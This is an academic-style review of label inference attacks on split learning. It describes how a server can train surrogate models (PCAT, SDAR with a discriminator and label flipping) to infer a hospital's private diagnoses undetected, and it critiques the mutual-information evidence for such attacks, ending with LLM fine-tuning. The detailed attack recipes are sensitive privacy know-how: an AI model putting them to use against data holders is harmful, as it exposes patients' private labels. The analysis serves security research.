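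Those weights are a large advantage. The hospital's diagnoses have shaped them through the gradients, and $m$ works well only on activations like the ones $f$ produces. The server can therefore judge a surrogate bottom model $\tilde f$ by how well it works together with $m$. It takes an auxiliary photograph $x'$ with a known label $y'$, adds a surrogate top model $\tilde g$, and lowers the loss

$$\ell\big(\tilde g(m(\tilde f(x'))),\, y'\big)$$

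by adjusting $\tilde f$ and $\tilde g$ but not $m$. If $\tilde f$ comes to resemble $f$, each labelled auxiliary photograph gives the server a labelled activation, which is exactly what it lacked. The surrogate top model learns from these activations how to read the server's own output. To infer a patient's diagnosis, the server takes the activation $z$ that the hospital sent and computes $\tilde g(m(z))$.

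The accuracy of such an attack therefore depends on the trained middle layers and the auxiliary data as well as the smashed data, and an adversary with only the smashed data would do worse. The hospital can't detect the attack, because the server still updates $m$ using only the hospital's data.

### Imitating the client with a small dataset

In *PCAT*, Gao and Zhang (2023) train the surrogates while the real network is still training. After each normal training step, the server draws a random batch of its own labelled samples and uses the current version of $m$ to update $\tilde f$ and $\tilde g$. The server needs a dataset for the same task, about 0.1% to 5% the size of the private one, but doesn't need to know the architecture of the client's layers.

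The server could also wait until training has finished and use only the final version of $m$, but this works less well. Gao and Zhang compared the two approaches in the simpler arrangement where the client shares its labels and the server runs all the remaining layers, including the last one. The server had ten labelled handwritten digits, one of each digit from 0 to 9. A network trained on those ten images alone classified 51.3% of new images correctly. A surrogate bottom model attached to the server's layers reached 83.1% when it was trained after those layers were finished, and 90.7% when it was trained alongside them. Skipping the first 100 batches, when the server's layers were still changing erratically, raised accuracy by about another percentage point.

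The U-shaped setting is harder for the server because it can't match its auxiliary samples to the labels in the client's current batch. When the client shares its labels, this matching makes the surrogate develop more like the original. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate's accuracy was 6.0 points below the complete network's with matching and 9.1 points below without it.

For the U-shaped setting, Gao and Zhang report the accuracy of the server's own network on new images, with surrogates at both ends. They also report the share of the client's labels that the server infers using the client's real activations and a surrogate only for the top model. The client kept the last two layers on MNIST and the last layer on CIFAR-10.

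| Dataset | Labelled images per class | Server's own network | Client's labels inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 72.3% | 82.7% |
| MNIST | 5 | 91.8% | 96.6% |
| MNIST | 25 | 97.0% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 36.3% | 19.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 65.4% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 76.2% | 92.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 93.3% | 93.2% |

The server usually infers the client's labels more accurately than it classifies new images with its own surrogate models, because the client's bottom model was trained on 45,000 images and the surrogate bottom model on a few hundred. With 25 images per class, the difference is 24 percentage points. With ten per class, label inference is less accurate than classifying new images, and the attack gets only 19.3% of the labels right. The surrogate bottom and top models had evidently learned to work together to some extent, but the surrogate top model worked poorly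 on the real client's activations.

The label accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off at about 93%, the same as the complete network's accuracy on new images. This suggests that Gao and Zhang tested the attack on new images, although they describe it as inferring the labels of the private training data. The server's labelled examples came from that training set, so they were the right kind of data, but a real server would have to find its own.

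A server that still receives gradients may have an easier option, the gradient attack of Erdoğan and colleagues. In Gao and Zhang's tests, this attack recovered all the labels when the client kept only the last layer, while PCAT recovered 98.8% on MNIST and 93.4% on CIFAR-10. When the client kept two layers, the gradient attack fell to 9.1% and 8.1%, no better than guessing, while PCAT still reached 96.6% and 92.6%. PCAT's surrogate top model also keeps working after training, when the client no longer sends gradients.

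### How a surrogate can learn the wrong names

A low loss on the auxiliary data doesn't guarantee that the surrogates match the client's layers. Suppose the hospital's bottom model turns each photograph into a single number, about 2 for a melanoma and about −2 for a harmless lesion, and the server's layers pass the number on unchanged. The hospital's top model predicts melanoma when the number is positive. The surrogate bottom model could learn the reverse, giving melanomas −2 and harmless lesions 2, while the surrogate top model learns to predict melanoma when the number is negative. Together they would classify every auxiliary photograph correctly, but the surrogate top model would get every diagnosis wrong when the server applied it to the hospital's activations.

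This can't happen when the server has the real top model, because that model would misclassify the swapped activations and the loss would stay high. In the U-shaped setting, only $m$ is fixed. Its trained weights limit which arrangements work, since they amplify the differences that the hospital's network relies on, but they may not rule out every wrong arrangement.

### Aligning the surrogate with a discriminator

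Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, first tried plain surrogate training and found that the surrogate bottom model overfitted. In a test with shared labels, it fitted the server's own images about as well as the real network fitted the client's, yet its activations differed from the client's. Their attack, called SDAR, therefore adds a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the client's activations from the surrogate's. The surrogate bottom model then has two goals, to help classify the auxiliary images and to fool the discriminator:

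$$\ell\big(\tilde g(m(\tilde f(x'))),\, \tilde y'\big) - \lambda \log D(\tilde f(x')).$$

Here $D(\cdot)$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an activation came from the client, and $\tilde y'$ is the auxiliary label after the change described below. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.02 or 0.04, small enough to keep classification the main goal. The two networks train against each other, as in a generative adversarial network, where one network learns to produce imitations and the other learns to detect them.

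The discriminator lets the server use the smashed data directly while training the surrogate, which PCAT doesn't do. But it receives no labels in this setting, so it can't always detect swapped names. In the example with 2 and −2, if both classes are equally common, the surrogate's activations have the same distribution as the hospital's even with the names swapped. If 3% of lesions are melanomas in both datasets, the swap is obvious, because 97% of the hospital's activations lie near −2 and 97% of the surrogate's lie near 2.

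SDAR also changes some of the auxiliary labels at random. Each time the server uses an image, it replaces the label, with probability $p$, by one drawn at random from all the classes. The draw may return the original label, so with $p = 0.2$ and ten classes, 18% of labels actually change. Averaged over many draws, the target for the true class is

$$1 - p + \frac{p}{C} = 0.82,$$

where $C$ is the number of classes, and the target for each other class is 0.02. The average loss is therefore lowest when the surrogates give the true class a probability of 82%. Without flipping, they could keep lowering the loss by becoming ever more confident about images they had memorised. They can't memorise the flipped labels either, because the server draws new ones each time.

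When Zhu and colleagues left this step out on CIFAR-10, label accuracy dropped sharply, in the worst case almost to zero. They attribute the failure to overfitting. Ordinary overfitting would explain accuracy near the chance level of 10%, but accuracy near zero means that the surrogate top model consistently mislabeled the classes. Something like the swap described above may have happened.

### How accurate is SDAR?

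Zhu and colleagues tested the attack on ResNet-20, an image classifier with 20 layers arranged mostly in nine blocks, and on PlainNet-20, a similar network without the shortcut connections that add a block's input to its output. They varied the split level, their term for the number of blocks in the client's bottom model, from four to seven. At level 7, the client runs the first 15 layers and the server runs the next four. The client always keeps the final averaging step and the last layer.

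The server had an auxiliary dataset as large as the private one, with no images in common. The full version of *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) gives the average label accuracy over five runs. These are the results for ResNet-20:

| Dataset | Classes | SDAR, level 4 | PCAT, level 4 | SDAR, level 7 | PCAT, level 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 98.6% | 88.7% | 98.7% | 15.5% |
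| STL-10 | 10 | 94.9% | 24.3% | 96.2% | 18.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 75.2% | 45.3% | 73.8% | 2.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 41.2% | 33.3% | 37.2% | 1.0% |

STL-10 and Tiny ImageNet contain somewhat larger photographs than the CIFAR datasets. At level 7, SDAR's accuracy was about 74 times chance on both CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, but it got most Tiny ImageNet labels wrong. Accuracy on PlainNet-20 was similar or slightly lower. PCAT was more accurate than SDAR in only one of the 32 comparisons, by 0.2 points.

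SDAR's accuracy hardly depends on the split level, probably because moving the first cut doesn't move the second. The server's output always comes from the last convolutional layer, where training should have grouped the classes most tightly. Even at level 7, running 16 of the network's 20 layers doesn't protect the client's labels.

SDAR infers the labels of training images, so its accuracy is best compared with how well the network fits its training data. With shared labels, ResNet-20 correctly classified 96.3% of its CIFAR-100 training images at the same split level. SDAR's 73.8% is more than 20 points lower, so the server's output probably contains label information that the surrogate top model misses.

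Clustering might recover some of it, as Liu and Lyu's near-perfect result on CIFAR-10 training images suggests. Zhu and colleagues didn't try clustering the server's output. A server could group its output first and use the surrogate top model only to assign a label to each group, which would require far fewer correct predictions.

### Why do the two papers disagree about PCAT?

PCAT inferred about 93% of CIFAR-10 labels in Gao and Zhang's experiments, but only 15.5% at level 7 in those by Zhu and colleagues, who gave it far more auxiliary data. Several differences could explain the gap. Gao and Zhang's client ran only four convolutional layers, and their network was much wider, with up to 512 filters per layer instead of 64. Wider layers send more numbers per image. Their server also had samples from the private dataset itself. Zhu and colleagues wrote their own version of PCAT from the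 published description because the code was not yet public.

On CIFAR-10 with PlainNet-20 at level 4, PCAT averaged 42.1% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 45.7 points. A standard deviation that large is possible only if nearly every run ends close to 0% or 100%. For example, two runs at 98% and three at 5% would give almost exactly these figures. PCAT therefore seems to work almost perfectly in some runs and fail completely in others, depending on whether the surrogates settle on the client's arrangement of the classes. In a successful run, the server would learn nearly all the labels, although it might not know that the run had succeeded.

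SDAR is much more consistent, with standard deviations below 1 point on CIFAR-10, but its figures are also somewhat favourable. Zhu and colleagues tried several combinations of $\lambda$ and $p$ for each dataset and network and reported the best, and they restarted the attack in a few runs where it failed to converge. They argue that a real server could also repeat the attack with different settings and keep all the results, but it would have to choose between them without knowing the labels. SDAR also reconstructs the private images, so for pictures of cats and dogs the server could check whether the inferred labels fit. For skin lesions, the server would need a dermatologist, and the reconstructed images might be too blurred to judge.

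Repeating the attack would take little time. With shared labels at level 7, a training step took 0.17 seconds with SDAR running and 0.13 seconds with PCAT.

### Reconstructing the photographs instead

Some attacks try to recover the inputs and could expose labels as a by-product. *Pixel-Wise Reconstruction of Private Data in Split Federated Learning* (Huang, Li and He, 2023) studies a variant of split learning in which many clients train at the same time and a server regularly averages their bottom models. According to Shabbir and colleagues, the attacking server trains a generator, a network that produces artificial images called pseudo-samples, and uses these images to train an inverse model that turns smashed data back into photographs.

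Two losses keep the pseudo-samples balanced across classes. In generators of this kind, a one-hot loss usually rewards images that a classifier assigns confidently to one class, whichever it is. An entropy loss rewards variety. If $\bar p_c$ is the average predicted probability of class $c$ over a batch, the generator tries to raise

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_c \bar p_c \log \bar p_c .$$

If the classifier gives every pseudo-sample a 90% probability of being harmless, the average is $(0.9, 0.1)$ and $H$ is 0.33. If it instead gives half of them a 90% probability of being melanomas, the average is $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $H$ reaches its maximum of 0.69. Without this loss, the generator might produce only the class that is easiest to imitate.

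The inverse model must also pass two consistency checks. Running a reconstructed photograph through the client's layers again should give roughly the original smashed data, and an image converted to smashed data and back should look roughly the same. The attack therefore uses the generator and a way to run the client's layers, or a copy of them, in addition to the smashed data. Shabbir and colleagues list it among the attacks that benefit from knowing the client's architecture.

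They also classify it as label inference, but its main purpose is to reconstruct photographs, and they give no label accuracy for it. To obtain labels, the server would have to show the photographs to a person or run a classifier on them. This can reveal only labels that are visible in the photograph, so the server would miss a melanoma that looks harmless. A hospital using the U-shaped setting also keeps the top model, so the server would need a surrogate top model to get class predictions for its pseudo-samples.

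Reconstruction quality doesn't necessarily indicate label accuracy either. In the U-shaped experiments with SDAR on CIFAR-10, label accuracy stayed above 98% while the mean squared error of the reconstructed images rose from 0.0085 at level 4 to 0.0247 at level 7. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the typical error per pixel grew from about 0.09 to 0.16. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024) also builds a surrogate of the client but uses it to recover inputs, so its reconstruction results don't necessarily show how accurately it could infer labels.

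### What if the server's data differ from the client's?

All these attacks work best when the auxiliary data resemble the private data, but most of the experiments that vary this resemblance don't measure label accuracy. The results below, except those in the first row, come from the setup where the client shares its labels.

| Change to the server's data | Attack | Measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
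| 10 CIFAR-10 images per class instead of 25 | PCAT | Labels inferred | 19.3% instead of 89.1% |
| No examples of the digit 3 | PCAT | Accuracy on images of 3s | 95.0%; complete network 99.1% |
| No examples of deer | PCAT | Accuracy on images of deer | 70.2%; complete network 95.2% |
| One twentieth as many CIFAR-10 images | SDAR | Reconstruction error | 0.030 instead of 0.021 |
| 10 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes missing | SDAR | Reconstruction error | 0.033 instead of 0.022 |

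The server's good results with missing classes probably don't carry over to label inference in the U-shaped setting. When the client shares its labels, the server has the real last layer, which was trained on thousands of images of deer. The surrogate bottom model only has to produce suitable activations for a deer, and the last layer maps them to the label "deer". In the U-shaped setting, the surrogate top model has to learn that mapping from the auxiliary data. If those data contain no deer, training lowers the score for "deer" on every image, and the server will almost never infer that label. With 10 of 100 equally common classes missing, SDAR could infer at most 90% of labels correctly. If it did as well on the remaining classes as it did with complete data, it would get about 66% right.

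For the hospital, the missing class could be a rare diagnosis such as melanoma. A server with no melanomas in its auxiliary data would label every case as harmless. Whoever runs the server might still notice a small, separate group of activations and guess which diagnosis it represents.

Both attacks also require every auxiliary class to be one of the client's classes, so the server couldn't use CIFAR-100 to attack a CIFAR-10 network. The class proportions may also matter for SDAR. Suppose half of the server's photographs show melanomas, compared with 3% of the hospital's. The discriminator could then detect even a perfect surrogate, because far too many of the surrogate's activations would lie in the melanoma region. To avoid detection completely, the surrogate would have to place 47 of the 50 melanomas in every 100 auxiliary photographs among the harmless lesions. The small weight on the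 discriminator limits this effect, and a server that knows the prevalence can avoid it by using melanomas less often.

A difference in the images themselves is harder to correct. The hospital may use a special camera with its own lighting, while the public photographs come from ordinary phones. Gao and Zhang tested such a mismatch by replacing the server's CIFAR-10 pictures with ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes. The surrogate classified new images less accurately as the server's data became less like the client's. Gao and Zhang didn't repeat the test for label inference, and Zhu and colleagues always took the server's images from the same collection as the client's. The 98% figure for CIFAR-10 therefore applies to a server with a large, labelled and closely matched dataset, which would be hard to obtain for many medical tasks.

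## Does training put the labels into the activations, or were they already in the data?

If melanomas look different enough from harmless lesions, the clinic might not need the hospital's gradients to infer the diagnoses. It could group its own photographs by appearance, ask a dermatologist to diagnose one from each group, and get most diagnoses right before any joint training. An attack on the smashed data from those photographs would also succeed, but split learning would contribute little to its success.

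Liu and colleagues argued in March 2026 that much of the published success of clustering and model completion attacks comes from testing them on datasets whose features already fall into the same groups as the labels, which makes the high accuracy largely an illusion. They think the bottom model mainly learns to extract features, while the top model learns most of the mapping from features to labels. A month earlier, *Is the Trigger Essential?* (2026), which shares three authors with the critique, had assumed the opposite, that a well-trained network's activations capture the labels. Its adversary used a few labelled samples to find the centre of each class and then clustered the activations.

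### What the critique measured

Liu and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CINIC-10, house numbers (SVHN) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). They divided the columns of each image among one to 16 feature-holding parties (at most 14 for MNIST) and gave each party its own bottom model. They then estimated the mutual information between each layer's output and the labels.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The uncertainty in a label $Y$ is its entropy, $H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$, measured in bits. If $H(Y\mid X)$ is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing $X$, the mutual information is

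$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X).$$

If half of all lesions are melanomas, the label's entropy $H(Y)$ is 1 bit. Suppose each photograph suggests one diagnosis, and that diagnosis is right 90% of the time. About 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain after seeing the photograph, so the photograph and the label share about 0.53 bits of information.

The estimates generally rose with depth. The top model's highest value was 13.17 to 306.92 times the bottom model's, and the ratio grew with the number of parties. Liu and colleagues call the top model's larger role "model compensation". They also present a proof that mutual information with the labels increases from layer to layer.

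### Can mutual information rise with depth?

Let $T$ be a layer's output for the photograph $X$. The information that $X$ and $T$ together give about the label can be split in two ways:

$$I(X,T;Y) = I(X;Y) + I(T;Y\mid X) = I(T;Y) + I(X;Y\mid T).$$

The term $I(T;Y\mid X)$ is what the layer's output adds for someone who already has the photograph. Once the weights are fixed, the layer computes its output from the photograph alone, so this term is zero. Therefore

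$$I(T;Y) = I(X;Y) - I(X;Y\mid T) \le I(X;Y).$$

By the data-processing inequality, no calculation on the photograph can increase its mutual information with the diagnosis, so a layer can only preserve or reduce that information.

Liu and colleagues assume in their proof that the label is independent of the input once the layer's output is known, which makes $I(X;Y\mid T)$ zero. They conclude that $I(T;Y) = I(X;Y) + I(T;Y\mid X)$ is at least as large as $I(X;Y)$. But $I(T;Y\mid X)$ is also zero, so $I(T;Y) = I(X;Y)$. Mutual information with the label therefore stays the same from layer to layer under their assumption. In general, it can fall but not rise.

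The assumption comes from treating the label as if the network had produced it. That would be reasonable for the network's prediction, but the label here is a diagnosis from a biopsy, and a layer that discards a detail of the photograph may discard information about that diagnosis.

With one feature-holding party, the top model computes everything from the bottom model's output, so the true ratio of top to bottom can't exceed 1. The reported range of 13.17 to 306.92 appears to include these networks. The attack results in the same paper also show that the estimates must be far off. Fano's inequality, a standard result, gives the least information that activations $Z$ must contain if someone can infer labels from them with error rate $e$. For $C$ equally common classes,

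$$I(Z;Y) \ge \log_2 C - h(e) - e\log_2(C-1),$$

where $h(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$. On MNIST with one party, clustering the activations gave 85.5% of labels correctly. The activations must therefore contain at least 2.27 bits about the digit. Ten equally common digits have an entropy of only 3.32 bits, so no layer of the top model could contain even 1.5 times as much.

Such errors are easy to make because mutual information is hard to estimate when activations have many dimensions. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes one estimator that can't return more than the logarithm of the batch size and another whose variance grows at least exponentially with the true value. Common estimators also tend to give higher values when samples of the same class lie close together. The rising curves may therefore reflect a real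 change in how the network arranges label information, even though the total amount can't have risen.

### Information that a simple rule can use

Xu and colleagues offer a better measure for this purpose. They fix a set $\mathcal V$ of prediction rules that an observer is able to use, such as all linear classifiers. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any of those rules can reach:

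$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V} \mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\big],$$

where $f[X](Y)$ is the probability that rule $f$ gives to the true label. Usable information is the reduction from the uncertainty without $X$:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X).$$

If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible rule, this quantity equals ordinary mutual information. If $\mathcal V$ is smaller, processing the data can increase this quantity. For example, the encrypted and decrypted versions of a message contain the same information for someone with unlimited computing power, but most readers can use only the decrypted one.

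Suppose a lesion is a melanoma exactly when its size category changed over the past year. Let $a$ be 1 if it was large last year and $b$ be 1 if it is large now, with all four combinations equally common. The pair $(a,b)$ determines the diagnosis, so the mutual information is 1 bit. A linear classifier that adds up weighted versions of $a$ and $b$ can do no better than give every patient a 50% probability, so its usable information is zero. If a layer computes $|a-b|$, the same kind of classifier can read off the diagnosis:

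| | Mutual information | Usable by a linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Input $(a,b)$ | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Layer output $\lvert a-b\rvert$ | 1 bit | 1 bit |

*Data Checklist* (2024) points out that a learned feature doesn't create new information and can only make existing information more usable. This resolves much of the disagreement. The labels were "already in the data" because the photographs contain all the information a layer can carry about a new patient. Training can still matter a great deal to an adversary with one reference example per class, because that adversary can use only distances. The linear probes described earlier measure how much information a linear classifier can use, and this amount rises with depth.

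### What several parties add together

Besides usable information, combining data from several parties can make a top model look better informed than a bottom model. In the example above, suppose one clinic photographed the lesions last year and has only $a$, while another photographed them this year and has only $b$. Neither clinic alone has any information about the diagnosis, but together they have 1 bit. When the hospital combines their activations, the mutual information itself rises above that of either clinic.

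Liu and colleagues include this step in their proof, and their measurements fit it. The estimates on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10 stayed about the same across the cut with one party but jumped there with several. They interpret the jump as the top model making up for weak bottom models, but combining the features could produce it by itself. Comparing the top model with all the parties' activations taken together would check this, but they don't report that comparison.

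It is easier to accept their finding that each party can infer less from its activations as the number of parties grows. A party with one sixteenth of an image has less information, whatever the network learns. Fu and colleagues found a similar effect on breast tissue data with the version of their attack that tampers with training. Its F1 score stayed above 0.70 with up to eight participants but fell to 0.64 with ten. Giving the adversary two features that overlapped with those of other participants raised the score to 0.76.

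### Why training samples are different

The data-processing inequality treats the weights as fixed, which is reasonable for a patient who arrives after training. For a patient in the training data, the weights depend partly on the diagnosis, so training can give the adversary information about the patient that isn't in the photograph.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?*, use this to define an attack's advantage. They compare it with the Bayes classifier, the best possible rule for predicting a label from the features:

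$$\text{advantage} = \text{attack accuracy} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_y P(y\mid x_i).$$

Suppose 70% of lesions with a certain appearance are melanomas. The Bayes classifier calls all of them melanomas and is right 70% of the time. If an attack correctly labels 85% of such lesions in the training data, the extra 15 percentage points must come from the private diagnoses. On new patients, no attack that uses only their photographs can average more than 70% accuracy on such lesions.

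Accuracy can be high even when the advantage is negative. Wu and colleagues trained models on advertising records while adding noise to protect the labels. About 97% of users hadn't clicked, and predictions from the more strongly protected models matched about 97% of the training labels. But when clicks and non-clicks counted equally, those predictions were less accurate than the estimated features-only baseline.

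This standard is strict, because a real adversary rarely has the Bayes classifier. A clear photograph shows whether an animal is a cat or a dog, so the Bayes classifier would be almost perfect and no attack could have a large advantage over it. *Antipodes of Label Differential Privacy* (2021) distinguishes such tasks, where the features determine the label, from tasks where the outcome remains uncertain. Private labels can reveal much more in the second kind of task, such as predicting whether someone will buy a product after seeing an advertisement.

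The baseline also depends on who the adversary is. The clinic has the photographs, so it makes sense to subtract what it could have inferred from them, but a server in the U-shaped setting doesn't have them. Wu and colleagues note that on CIFAR-10, the features-only baseline is above 80% for an adversary who knows the features but only 10% for one who doesn't. A server that infers a diagnosis from the hospital's activations has learned something new, even if any dermatologist could have made that diagnosis from the photograph.

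### What happened when the classes changed

To test whether the attacks depend on natural groups, Liu and colleagues merged the original classes into fewer, broader ones. They call this task reassignment. For MNIST, the third new task was to tell odd digits from even ones. For CIFAR-10, the first had five classes, such as "pet" for cats and dogs and "ungulate" for deer and horses. They made three new tasks for each dataset, each with fewer classes than the last, and trained a network for each task. These are the scores they report for one feature-holding party:

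| Attack and dataset | Original task | New task 1 | New task 2 | New task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering, MNIST | 85.5% | 37.5% | 25.6% | 17.0% |
| Clustering, CIFAR-10 | 18.7% | 17.3% | 11.6% | 10.9% |
| Clustering, CINIC-10 | 13.8% | 12.3% | 11.8% | 10.8% |
| Clustering, SVHN | 20.5% | 11.5% | 9.7% | 9.6% |
| Clustering, GTSRB | 36.3% | 12.7% | 11.5% | 4.4% |
| Model completion, MNIST | 93.9% | 47.1% | 27.3% | 18.7% |
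| Model completion, CIFAR-10 | 29.6% | 23.5% | 17.3% | 15.3% |
| Model completion, CINIC-10 | 26.8% | 21.5% | 16.6% | 16.3% |
| Model completion, SVHN | 64.5% | 31.8% | 19.9% | 14.5% |
| Model completion, GTSRB | 64.7% | 28.6% | 21.0% | 7.3% |

The accuracies for the new tasks are scaled down, which makes the drops look larger. Liu and colleagues divided each accuracy by the chance level of the new task and multiplied it by that of the original. Guessing odd or even is right 50% of the time, while guessing a digit is right 10% of the time, so they divided the odd-or-even accuracies by 5, and a perfect attack would have scored 20%. Before scaling, the accuracies were 85% for clustering and 93% for model completion.

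A fairer comparison asks how much of the distance between guessing and a perfect score the attack covers, $(a-c)/(1-c)$ for accuracy $a$ and chance level $c$:

| | Original task | New task |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering, MNIST, odd or even | 84% | 70% |
| Model completion, MNIST, odd or even | 93% | 87% |
| Clustering, CIFAR-10, five classes | 10% | 18% |
| Model completion, CIFAR-10, five classes | 22% | 34% |

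On this measure, the attacks did somewhat worse on MNIST and somewhat better on CIFAR-10, probably because animals they had previously confused, such as cats and dogs, now had the same label.

The MNIST result may even be evidence against the critique. Odd digits don't look alike, and a 3 looks more like an 8 than like a 1. If the clustering attack used one cluster per class, as it normally does, it sorted the activations into two groups that matched odd and even 85% of the time. Grouping the images by appearance would be unlikely to do that, so the label holder's gradients must have pushed the bottom model towards that arrangement. Clustering the raw images into two groups would test this directly.

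Liu and colleagues also show that the mutual information between features and labels falls from task to task along with the attack scores. Both would fall even if every attack were perfect. A clear image of a digit gives 3.32 bits about which of the ten digits it is but only 1 bit about whether it is odd. The highest possible attack score also falls, from 100% to 20%.

Some attacks did fail. Clustering on house numbers scored slightly below the 10% expected from guessing on two of the new tasks. Liu and colleagues say the same of traffic signs, but the lowest score in the table, 4.4%, is almost twice the 2.3% expected from guessing evenly among 43 signs.

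These experiments also used a cut five layers from the end of the network, the earliest that Liu and colleagues tested. Clustering was more accurate on all five datasets with the cut at the second-to-last layer. Model completion improved too, for example from 26.5% to 52.8% on CINIC-10. The photographs and labels were the same at both cuts, so a natural match between them can't explain the difference. The label holder's gradients had trained more layers in the deeper bottom models. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the bottom model may still capture some label information, and their proposed defence, moving the cut towards the input, relies on this.

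The critique's practical advice holds up better than its theory. Near-perfect results on easy datasets don't predict what an adversary can do when the network is cut early, when the adversary holds only a small share of the features, or when the classes don't match visual appearance. An attack's accuracy also needs to be compared with what the adversary could have achieved without split training.

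### How to separate the two sources

Zheng and colleagues define the "bottom model advantage" as an attack's error without the trained bottom model minus its error with that model. If the advantage is zero, the adversary gained nothing from split training. The result depends on which of several possible controls replaces the bottom model.

Clustering the raw inputs shows whether the classes form groups before training. Jiang and colleagues found that they do for breast tumours. Clustering matched 93.2% of diagnoses with six of the 30 measurements, and 88.4% with three. The jointly trained networks were about 91% to 98% accurate, so training could add little to the separation already in the data.

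Raw pixels are a weak baseline for photographs, but an adversary can first train a network on them without any labels. Jiang and colleagues cite contrastive clustering, which reaches 79% on CIFAR-10 this way. Liu and Lyu got 72.3% on new images by clustering smashed data, so an adversary with the photographs might have done just as well on new images without the bottom model. Liu and Lyu's near-perfect result on training images is much harder to explain by the photographs alone.

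Layers with random weights can make classes easier to separate, as Alain and Bengio found with handwritten digits. Running the attack on an untrained bottom model with the same architecture and frozen weights would measure how much of the result comes from the architecture.

One control is to train a model from scratch on the same few labels, which gives the adversary everything except the joint training. Fu and colleagues ran this control on CIFAR-10, and Zheng and colleagues ran it on three image datasets and one text dataset. The latter also used k-means on raw inputs as the control for their clustering attack. With two of the three defences they tested, the attack that used a few labels rarely did as badly as training from scratch, so the trained bottom model was evidently useful to the adversary even when defended.

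A public pre-trained encoder is the most realistic baseline for photographs and text. The main experiments by Fu and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues omit it, so their results may overstate how much the adversary gains from split training.

One way to test this is to give some training samples random labels. *Antipodes of Label Differential Privacy* adds mislabelled samples to its tests so that an attack can't succeed just by predicting the label from the features. In split learning, the hospital could similarly assign random classes to a few training images and check whether the adversary recovers them. With ten classes, an attack that relied only on the images would match these labels 10% of the time, and any accuracy above that would have to come from training. However, this control measures memorisation of individual labels and would miss much of what the bottom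 model learns about the classes in general.

### Dividing up one attack's accuracy

The experiment by Fu and colleagues on CIFAR-10 has enough controls for a rough calculation. With 40 labels and half of each picture, the attack was 80.2% accurate on training pictures and 63.0% on new ones, compared with about 17% on both from a random start. The 80.2% can be divided as follows:

| Source | Calculation | Percentage points |
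|---|---|---|
| Chance | One in ten | 10.0 |
| The pictures and 40 labels, without joint training | 17.0 − 10.0 | 7.0 |
| Joint training, helping on new pictures too | 63.0 − 17.0 | 46.0 |
| Joint training, helping only on training pictures | 80.2 − 63.0 | 17.2 |
| Total | | 80.2 |

On these figures, joint training accounts for 63.2 of the 80.2 points, but the second and third rows depend heavily on the baseline. If a public image model given the same half-pictures and 40 labels reached 60% on both training and new pictures, the pictures would account for 50 points. Joint training would account for 3 points on pictures in general, plus the same 17.2 on training pictures. If the public model reached 75%, the third row would be negative, and the adversary would do better to use the public model for new pictures.

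The last row wouldn't change in either case, because an attack that never used the private labels should do about equally well on training and new pictures. That row is therefore the firmest evidence in this experiment that training put private labels into the bottom model. For advertising clicks and Yahoo Answers, the attack does almost equally well on training and new examples. It may still have benefited there from what the bottom model learned about the classes in general, but Fu and colleagues compared it with a random start only on CIFAR-10.

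## Does fine-tuning a large language model leak labels in the same way?

Most of the image networks described so far learned their task from scratch during joint training. A large language model has already learned from public text, and clients often fine-tune it by training only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. During fine-tuning, the activations still come to reveal class labels, such as whether a review is positive. When the model is instead trained to predict the next word, the labels are the private text itself, and the server can often recover that text before training has grouped the activations by label.

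### What a small adapter can change

LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular kind of adapter, leaves each original weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, so a layer computes

$$Wx + BAx.$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights, while $A$ and $B$ together contain 65,536 at rank 8.

Even a rank-1 adapter can be enough to separate two classes. $B$ is then a single column $b$, $A$ is a single row $a$, and the adapter adds $(a\cdot x)\,b$ to the layer's output. If $a\cdot x$ is about 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, a vector $b$ of length 3 moves the two groups about 6 units further apart. The label holder's gradients train $a$ and $b$ just as they trained the clinic's bottom model.

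### Class labels and next-token labels

A class label describes a whole text, so a server can have the text and still not know the label. For example, a bank might match public social media pages to its own private financial records and fine-tune a model to predict the records from the pages.

Models that write text learn to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In the sentence "Biopsy confirmed melanoma today", the label for "confirmed" is "melanoma", and the label for "melanoma" is "today". For a text $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the loss is

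$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t),$$

so the labels are the text shifted by one position. Recovering them therefore amounts to recovering the text, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*. A server that already has the text has these labels too. They can be private only if the client keeps the text to itself, as in the U-shaped setting.

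### How fine-tuning exposes class labels

The main study of class labels is *Label Privacy in Split Learning for Large Models with Parameter-Efficient Training*, by Zmushko and colleagues (2024). In their setup, the server has the texts and runs the pre-trained model, while the client has the labels and a final linear layer. This resembles the vertical setting, except that the client also stores the adapter, sends it to the server with each request and updates it.

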